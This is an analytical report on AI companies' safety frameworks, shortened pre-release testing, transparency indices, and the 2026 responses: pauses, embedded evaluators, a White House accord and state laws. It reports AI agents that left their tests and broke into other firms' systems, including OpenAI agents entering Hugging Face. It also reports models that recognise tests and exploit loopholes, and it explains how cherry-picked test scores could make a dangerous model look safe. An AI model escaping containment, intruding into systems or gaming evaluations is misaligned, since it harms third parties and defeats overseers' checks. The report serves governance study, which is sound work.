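In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's new monitoring added about 20% to its computing needs.

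OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by early December, but it has described its new practices in a series of posts. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, designated Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model and set out stronger safeguards. Because OpenAI announced the designation and the safeguards together, outsiders can't tell whether the 2025 rule to halt development ever took effect. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later that month, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said a framework to codify this was in progress.

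These practices appear stricter than the 2025 text, which required most safeguards only before release unless a model was Critical. But if a company has described a practice only in a post, it can abandon that practice without formally revising anything. In May, OpenAI also published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties, although OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. The company's commitments are now spread across several documents that have to be read together.

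### Whether weaker texts meant weaker practice

Stelling and colleagues caution that a published framework may not match what a company does. Anthropic's actions in 2026 support this. In February it dropped its promise to pause but did not lower its existing safeguards. InfoCom, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and that the company described the delay as unrelated to any security incident.

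OpenAI also did more than its written commitments seemed to require. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company paused internal training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. By its own account, this put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, and it did not know whether its rivals were being as careful. So a developer with a competitor clause does not always use it to justify a lower standard.

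These examples come from the companies' own statements, and OpenAI acted only after a serious failure. They show that weakening a written commitment does not immediately weaken practice, but they don't show that the commitment is unimportant. Anthropic says it built better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content because it needed them to comply with its old policy. A company under pressure may find a voluntary precaution easier to drop than one it has promised in writing.

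### Whether other companies followed Anthropic

Developers borrow from one another's frameworks. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledged taking ideas from Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic broadened its competitor clause in October 2024, and OpenAI and DeepMind added their own within a year. The companies may have imitated one another, but they also faced the same competitive pressure and could have reached similar conclusions independently.

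There is less evidence that Anthropic's February 2026 revision led companies in general to weaken their safety commitments. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken theirs without adding anything in return. Two months later, DeepMind strengthened more commitments than it weakened. xAI and Naver mostly weakened theirs that summer, but xAI had already been doing so in 2025.

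Meta's revision in April 2026 is the most suggestive case. It changed the instruction for a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The practical difference may be small, because the old text also required Meta to reduce the risk to a moderate level, and the new one requires strong evidence that the mitigations will withstand attacks. Meta published the new framework only six weeks after Anthropic's revision, but the framework is more than 40 pages long, so Meta had probably begun writing it before Anthropic announced its own.

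## How testing is shortened, withheld or gamed before release

After training a model and before releasing it, a developer decides how long to test it, which outsiders can examine it, which version they see, what to publish and who can stop the launch. The developer can weaken testing through any of these decisions without changing its written safety framework.

### How long testers get

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to assess new models. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the story relied on eight people familiar with the matter and also said that OpenAI was devoting fewer resources to the work. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI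 models can do, wrote that month that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time.

OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, and that it used automated tests and tested near-final versions of its models. When the AI newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework, but neither response established how long the tests took.

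The comparison with GPT-4 is somewhat unfair because GPT-4 was a large advance on earlier models. Developers now release smaller improvements more often and can reuse tests from one model to the next. Eight releases tested for three weeks each would get about as much testing in total as GPT-4 got in six months. But three weeks of testing may still miss a problem that takes two months to find in any one model.

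The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, surveyed nine developers in spring 2026 for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind both said that the longest continuous access they had given an outside tester before release was more than two weeks but no more than three. The index lists no such period for Anthropic or Meta. The companies reported these maximums themselves, and other testers may have had much less time. The figures don't show whether testing time has recovered, because they cover only outside testers and the 2025 story was also about staff.

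### Access, versions and the power to say no

Time is of limited use to testers without enough access to the model. A released model usually refuses dangerous requests, so testers need a version without those refusals to find out what it could do. OpenAI and Meta gave some outside testers such a version. Google DeepMind switched off the safety filters relevant to each tester's subject. Anthropic let UK AISI read the full reasoning that Claude Opus 4.7 produced before answering, which helps testers look for deception.

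The table shows what the index records about each company's main model.

| Developer and model | Outside testers before release | Was the released version the one tested? | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, UK AISI | Yes | Testers need approval to publish pre-release results |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | No, but Google described the later changes | Google publishes its own summary |
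| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Yes | Testers can publish after Anthropic's review |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, Scale AI and others | Yes | Not stated |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None | Yes, but Z.ai gave no details of its tests | Not applicable |
| DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max, Mistral Large 3 | None mentioned publicly | Not stated | Not stated |

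The third column covers each company's last round of safety tests, which the company mostly ran itself. Outside testers often start with an earlier version of the model. OpenAI gave them early versions of GPT-5.5 as well as the release candidates.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the final say over what their own safety documents report about outside tests, so a reader of these documents can't tell what a company left out. OpenAI does check its summaries with the testers for accuracy, and testers can publish freely about experiments they run on the model after its release. Some government testers prefer to keep their full findings private.

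Both companies also offer to pay outside testers, and say payment never depends on the results. OpenAI says that CAISI, UK AISI and METR have no financial ties to it, though it gives testers free use of its models for their work.

None of the nine companies reported an independent review of its internal safety tests. Unlike an outside tester, a reviewer checks whether the company ran its own tests properly and drew reasonable conclusions from them.

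A test can also come too late even if it finishes before public release, because some risks, such as that a model might sabotage research or help an insider steal secrets, begin with internal use. OpenAI said outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after the company had begun using it widely internally. Meta said its outside tests finished before broad internal use.

The executives who want to launch a model mostly hold the power to stop it. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety group. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without senior executives' agreement. It also found no procedure at xAI that linked crossing a threshold to a decision about release. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that they could never really tell what the company had promised, or whether it had done it, because its safety procedures were so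 compartmentalised.

### Late and missing safety reports

Developers usually publish their test results in a document called a system card or model card. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 without one. It called the release experimental and published a short card about three weeks later, when many people were already using the model. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card in August.

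Google and OpenAI each argued, in effect, that the norm did not cover its release. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann would call this a dispute over application, which can clarify a norm. But if a company can label any release "experimental", it can postpone its report whenever it wants to release a model quickly.

The practice had improved by mid-2026, at least for the leading American companies' main models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published safety documents for the models in the index. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 is dated 17 November 2025, the day the company released the model. But the index covers only one main model per company, so it doesn't show how often developers release other models without a card.

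Some of the model cards contain little information. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 assigns the model no risk level and reports no tests of whether it could speed up AI research. The card for Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to a report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, for details of the tests.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results before or when they release a new frontier model, and to disclose how much outside testers were involved. These laws should make late reports rarer, but a developer could apparently meet the requirement on outside testers by saying that none were involved.

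### Chinese developers

The three Chinese companies in the index published very little about their models' dangerous abilities. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not mention tests for biological, chemical or cyber risks for the models in question. Z.ai published GLM-5's score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, but presented it as evidence of the model's skill rather than as part of a risk assessment. Z.ai, the only one of the three to answer the survey, said it had commissioned no outside tests before release.

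These companies may have run tests without disclosing them, and China requires security assessments for public AI services. A draft standard from Shanghai lists biological weapons, deception and self-replication among the dangers of large models, but its section on what developers should evaluate covers only cyberattacks.

A company's nationality does not reliably predict its results. Mistral, a French company, published no more about these risks than DeepSeek did. For risk assessment, the index's reviewers gave an F to Mistral and all three Chinese companies, and a D- to xAI.

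### Two indices of company behaviour

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators that cover the data and computing power they used, the model itself, and how people use it. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024 but above the 37 recorded in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14.

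Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the team added indicators, made several others stricter, and scored four companies for the first time, including the two with the lowest scores. In 2024 every company submitted its own report, but in 2025 the team gathered the information itself for six companies, including Mistral, whose score fell by 37 points.

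Some companies do seem to have become less open. Meta submitted a report in both years, yet its score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI. AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used to train its main model in 2024, but not in 2025. By contrast, Amazon lost only two points and Google six. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored in the middle group with most of the large American companies, so their silence about dangerous abilities does not reflect general secrecy.

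A company can disclose less without testing less. Suppose that Norvale, the invented developer, published all 20 of the safety tests it ran last year but only 10 of the 30 it ran this year. It published half as many tests, although it ran 50% more. A company could also publish more about fewer tests. Most of the transparency index is unrelated to safety tests, and Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to disclose their risk evaluations, though often without enough detail for others to repeat them.

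The AI Safety Index is broader and more subjective. For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected public evidence and survey answers up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblowing. Seven experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best and chose how to weight the indicators. The overall score is an average on the American scale, where an A is 4 and an F is 0. The table compares the overall scores with the winter grades and the summer 2025 scores from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

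| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | C+ | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | C+ | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | C | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | D | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 0.62 (F) | D | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba | Not graded | D- | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | D | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | D | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | 0.33 (F) |

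The trend depends on the starting point. Of the seven companies in both summer editions, six improved over the year and xAI's score fell. Since the winter edition, four companies' grades have fallen and only Meta's has risen. Small changes mean little, because the institute added a reviewer and two indicators after the winter edition, one of them on military use. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is so close to a C+ that the 2026 edition lists it as a C in one place and a C+ in another.

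The institute is also not neutral. It campaigns for regulation, and Fortune (2025) reported that its president, Max Tegmark, blamed the poor winter grades on a lack of regulation. Its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Neither measures how well a company tests its models. The grades for risk assessment are more relevant here, and even the three leaders got only a C+.

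### How far companies kept their 2023 promises

In 2023, before most companies had safety frameworks, fifteen signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models inside and outside the company, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on safety.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point for each indicator that its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had met. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

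Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (One passage in the paper gives the average as 22.9%, but the individual scores fit 17%.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the kinds of risk in the commitments, and only those two showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no published evidence, and does not necessarily mean that a company broke its promise. Companies had not promised to publish proof, except in the commitment on public reporting, and may have good reason not to describe their defences against theft. Some high scores are also misleading, as several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio because they made no models that produce either. The commitments were so vaguely worded that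 the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 scores.

The study shows that the White House had created no way to check whether companies kept their promises. It covers a single period, so it can't show whether compliance fell as competition increased.

### Choosing the best of many scores

A developer can also make a published result misleading without hiding or skipping a test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking of AI models. Visitors enter a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores.

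Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4.

Suppose Norvale has ten versions of a model, all with a true score of 1,300. Each receives a limited number of votes, so its measured score varies randomly around 1,300, with a standard deviation of 15 points. If Norvale publishes one version chosen at random, its expected score is 1,300. If it tests all ten and publishes the best, its expected score is about 1,323. With 27 versions, it would be about 1,330. Halden, a rival that tests only one version of an equally good model, would seem to be behind.

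Further votes should gradually remove this advantage, but Norvale may already have advertised the higher score. If the versions really differ, the gain can also be larger and last longer, because the company can choose the one voters like best. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a lead of that size means voters should prefer the higher-ranked model about 64% of the time.

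Companies also learn from the votes and questions they collect. The researchers estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. When the researchers trained a model with more of this data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. That test used the same kind of question, so the increase doesn't show that the model improved in general.

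Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard and thought they appeared too rarely. The researchers disclose this, and they ran private tests themselves to measure the effect. The Arena's organisers disputed parts of the study. Private testing also has legitimate uses, such as checking an unfinished model, and would do little harm if companies had to publish every score.

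Chatbot Arena measures popularity, not safety, but its scores influence the race. The shrinking gap between American and Chinese models that Abiri cites was measured with rankings of this kind. The AI Safety Index uses the Arena to help choose which companies to grade.

The same method could make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose a developer must add safeguards if its model scores 50% or more on a test of dangerous abilities. The model's true score is 52%, and results vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. A single test would give a score below 50% about 31% of the time. If the developer ran five independent tests and reported only the lowest score, that score would be below 50% about 84% of the time. There is no public evidence that any developer has done this, but developers rarely report how many times they ran a test before choosing a result.

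### Harder tests or more haste

Testing may also have weakened because tests have become harder to design as models have improved. Anthropic says recent models can solve nearly all of the usual hacking exercises, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of the tasks on one of them. Evaluators learn little from a test that almost every new model passes. Bengio and colleagues say models are also recognising tests more often and increasingly exploiting loopholes in them.

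The most informative tests can be slow and expensive. In a human uplift trial, researchers compare how well people do a dangerous task, or a safe substitute for it, with and without help from an AI model. None of the nine companies reported such a trial for the model that the 2026 index covered. Anthropic ran trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7. This could be a sign of haste, although a new trial might have added little because Anthropic had found Opus 4.7 less capable than another of its models, Mythos Preview.

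The difficulty of testing explains some of the other evidence less well. If testing is becoming harder, testers should need more time, yet the people who spoke to the *Financial Times* said they had less. Better automation could account for part of the reduction, as OpenAI suggested, but one tester called the shorter schedule reckless. Difficulty also doesn't explain why a company would publish a safety report weeks after releasing a model. A company with enough results to approve a model could publish at least a summary of them at release.

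Companies that face the same technical problems behave differently. Meta, unlike OpenAI, finished its outside tests before using its model widely. This suggests that companies have some choice and that competition is not a complete explanation, since all of them compete. Wan and colleagues conclude that differences in transparency mostly reflect how much each company cares about it rather than industry-wide pressures.

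Competition may put the most pressure on companies that are behind. In one version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, the weakest teams take the most risks. Most of the companies with failing grades in the 2026 index also trail the leaders. However, some of them have less money to spend on tests, and xAI's grade fell partly because its products had already caused harm.

The most direct evidence of haste therefore remains the 2025 reporting about OpenAI, which came from people who knew how much time they had but not necessarily why. Developers could easily supply better evidence by publishing when testers received the final version of each model and when it was released. Researchers could then check whether testing time falls when a rival is about to launch, and whether it falls as much for models that need the most difficult tests.

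## What has restored or replaced weakened norms

Rivalry between AI companies did not ease in the second half of 2026, but some weakened norms began to recover. The recovery started with a series of accidents during testing, after which companies paused some training, let outsiders work inside their offices and signed an accord at the White House. By December they had kept some promises and narrowed others.

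### Agents that left their tests

Between July and September 2026, several developers disclosed that AI agents in tests had reached other people's computer systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Anthropic has reported four cases and Meta has disclosed one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, puts the number of known incidents at 80, as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta is suing OpenAI, so he has a reason to count broadly.

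The incidents exposed a gap in the older norm of testing before release. Outside testers usually received a nearly finished model shortly before the public did, but these agents caused trouble while the developers were still building or testing them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the July incident. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the incident supports the argument. The companies therefore needed a norm that also covered development, because giving outside testers more time before a release would not have been enough.

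### Pauses and a call to slow down

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. These steps are better evidence of restraint than a statement would be, because the companies had to give something up. But the steps were temporary, and by November OpenAI was arranging for outsiders to examine what it called its largest reinforcement learning run to date.

Employees of AI companies signed an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow improvements to its models, and Anthropic committed to stronger outside checks. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised the same day to match that commitment and said evaluators would get "employee-like access". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's company supported the call for a slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump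 opposed it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

Anthropic itself has shown little sign of slowing down. From mid-August to late October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Most of that period came before Amodei's essay, so the estimate does not show that Anthropic ignored its own advice. But the company finished training another internal model in September or October.

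### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer's offices, on its computers, and can examine models and records that the developer doesn't release. After the July incident, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent only six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they left a good deal of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

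Anthropic went furthest in keeping its promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the six-member team has company hardware, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to these in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in its lowest tier need permission to publish.

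OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| Assessor and company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Redactions; some data closed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can freely talk to |
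| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, and later OpenAI's monitoring | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

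These terms fall short of what Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. An outside researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Employees often know which problems a company would rather not discuss, so this restriction could matter more than access to another model.

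OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It also accepted some terms that protect the assessors. It can't demand that Apollo redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce takes no payment, will report which of its access requests OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The two organisations intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027.

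Before the announcement, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. They have since said they fear a retreat from the September pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the July incident. He called the pledge an overpromise that the company wanted to walk back quietly. The published terms support his description, though former employees may have grievances.

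### What an outside check found

METR's work at Anthropic shows that an outsider with good access can reach conclusions that readers of a company's public report could not. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR also concluded that the public report understated how much Anthropic's progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

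Anthropic let METR publish these conclusions but redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger.

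This may well be true, and here competition limits openness even at a company that has let outsiders in. The public has to trust METR's judgement instead of checking its evidence. METR is in a fairly strong position because it relies on donations and takes no fee from developers. McCandlish also said that this review began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it, so the programme itself still has to produce results.

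### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under it, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
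2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that problems are fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three layers and oversees repairs.

This design is sensible in principle because it covers training, when the summer's incidents happened, and lets the auditor report to someone other than the executives who want to launch a model.

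The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Each company chooses its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text sets no common testing method. None of the four layers requires a company to publish anything. At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the signatories also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA. The companies write these standards themselves, so they can set the minimum low.

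The government could still take a larger role. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that its leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, so a signatory might face legal action for lying about following the accord, though not for leaving it.

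The accord has already influenced one company's behaviour, but its modest terms may also give that company an easier standard to be judged by. OpenAI said in a post, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, that its embedded assessments supported its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it plausible that the assessments satisfy the accord, but points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

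### State laws

State law is firmer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer has to do the following:

- publish a safety framework and follow it
- publish a report on each new frontier model when it releases the model
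- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally
- refrain from materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its own framework

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not retaliate against employees who report serious dangers. Even for the smallest developer classed as large, the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue, so the fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about a valuable model.

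The definition of an incident also has a gap. As passed in 2025, the act counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. A separate category covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. An agent that escapes a test and breaks into another company's systems without hurting anyone might fit neither category.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from January 2027 to developers above the same revenue threshold. It also requires them to publish a safety framework, gives them only 72 hours to report an incident, and sets up an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature had voted for fines ten times as high, but the governor negotiated them down.

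Disclosure laws let outsiders read a company's claims about itself, but someone still has to check them. California passed laws on AI auditing in 2026, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. By then developers will probably have released several more generations of models.

On 16 November, without waiting for audits, Bonta sued OpenAI on California's behalf under public nuisance and unfair competition law. He claims that the company's safety promises were deceptive, and wants a judge to order changes to its practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If the deception claim succeeds, companies will face a legal risk in California over their voluntary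 safety promises, which would give them more reason to keep them. It might also lead companies to promise less.

### Four questions for each measure

A measure protects the public better if it is binding, an outsider checks it, the results are public, and it would stay in force even if a rival ignored it.

| Measure | Binding? | Checked by an outsider? | Results public? | Survives a rival's defection? |
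|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses and the shelved model | No | No | Only the company's account | For weeks, so far |
| METR at Anthropic | Only by agreement | Yes | Yes, with redactions | Possibly, since Anthropic began first |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Only by agreement | Yes, within limits OpenAI helped set | Partly, when the reports come out | Untested |
| White House accord | No | Yes, by an auditor the company picks | Not required | Doubtful |
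| California and New York disclosure laws | Yes | By state officials, without routine testing | Mostly | Yes, for companies they cover |
| Illinois audits | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | No audits yet | Yes, for companies they cover |

No measure in force by December 2026 does well on all four. The binding measures rely mostly on what companies disclose, and those that give outsiders a close look are voluntary. European enforcement comes closest to combining legal force with outside scrutiny, since the Commission can evaluate a model and fine its developer, but it has barely begun.

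A state law applies to a company whatever its competitors do, but Congress may override the law if it decides that state rules are causing the United States to lose its lead over China.

### When competition raises standards

Competition can also push standards up, which the political scientist David Vogel called the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States. Manufacturers wanted to sell there, so they built cleaner cars and then had less reason to resist similar rules elsewhere. Other states adopted California's limits, and Congress later tightened the national ones. In Europe, German carmakers that already met American limits supported stricter European rules, which were harder for their French and Italian competitors to meet.

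There are signs of something similar in AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a single document designed to meet the baseline requirements of several frontier AI laws, including California's act and the EU's code of practice. Once a company has written such a document for one large market, meeting the same requirements in another takes little extra work. Embedded evaluation also spread through rivalry, because Altman made his pledge in response to Anthropic's. Critics could also compare OpenAI's terms with a real example, Anthropic's terms with METR.

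But Vogel's mechanism has limits, some of which he recognised himself. It needs a large market with strict rules, and companies that gain from spreading them. It also works much better for products than for the way companies make them. A government can turn away a polluting car at the border, but has less control over conditions in a foreign factory. The accidents of 2026 happened during development, which is more like manufacturing a product than selling it. A developer could keep a model out of California and still run dangerous tests on it elsewhere.

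A common standard can also end up weaker than one of the originals. New York's law lost most of its fines as it was revised to resemble California's. OpenAI's response to Anthropic shows that a rival can also match a promise in a day and then deliver less of it. Customers can't easily see the difference, whereas with cars they might see it in an exhaust test. The California effect is therefore more likely to spread published documents than expensive precautions inside a laboratory.

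### Why the recovery may not last

In the earlier cases, the repairs that lasted longest were written into rules. European Union law requires a road test for new cars, so the test continues even as attention to the Volkswagen scandal fades. The FAA, by contrast, chose to check each 737 MAX more closely, and it has begun to relax those checks. Most of the AI measures of 2026 are closer to voluntary decisions like the FAA's than to legal requirements. One of OpenAI's assessments lasts six weeks and another lasts four months, and the company is not obliged to renew either.

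The reasons for restraint will probably also weaken faster than the reasons to hurry. According to KSL, Anthropic was preparing in November for what could be the largest share offering ever. Shareholders would notice a delayed model at once but would not see an accident that the delay prevented.

Repeated incidents could even weaken the norm if they do little lasting damage, much as NASA came to accept eroded seals before the Challenger disaster. OpenAI replied to the California suit that every major lab has identified the same problem. This is a reasonable complaint about unequal treatment, but it is also how an organisation might begin to describe a failure as normal.

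A shock tends to strengthen the precautions that would have prevented it. After the summer, companies concentrated on isolating agents, monitoring them and detecting misbehaviour. Those steps do little to show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. SecureBio, which is reviewing the biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report, is in Anthropic's lowest tier of access.
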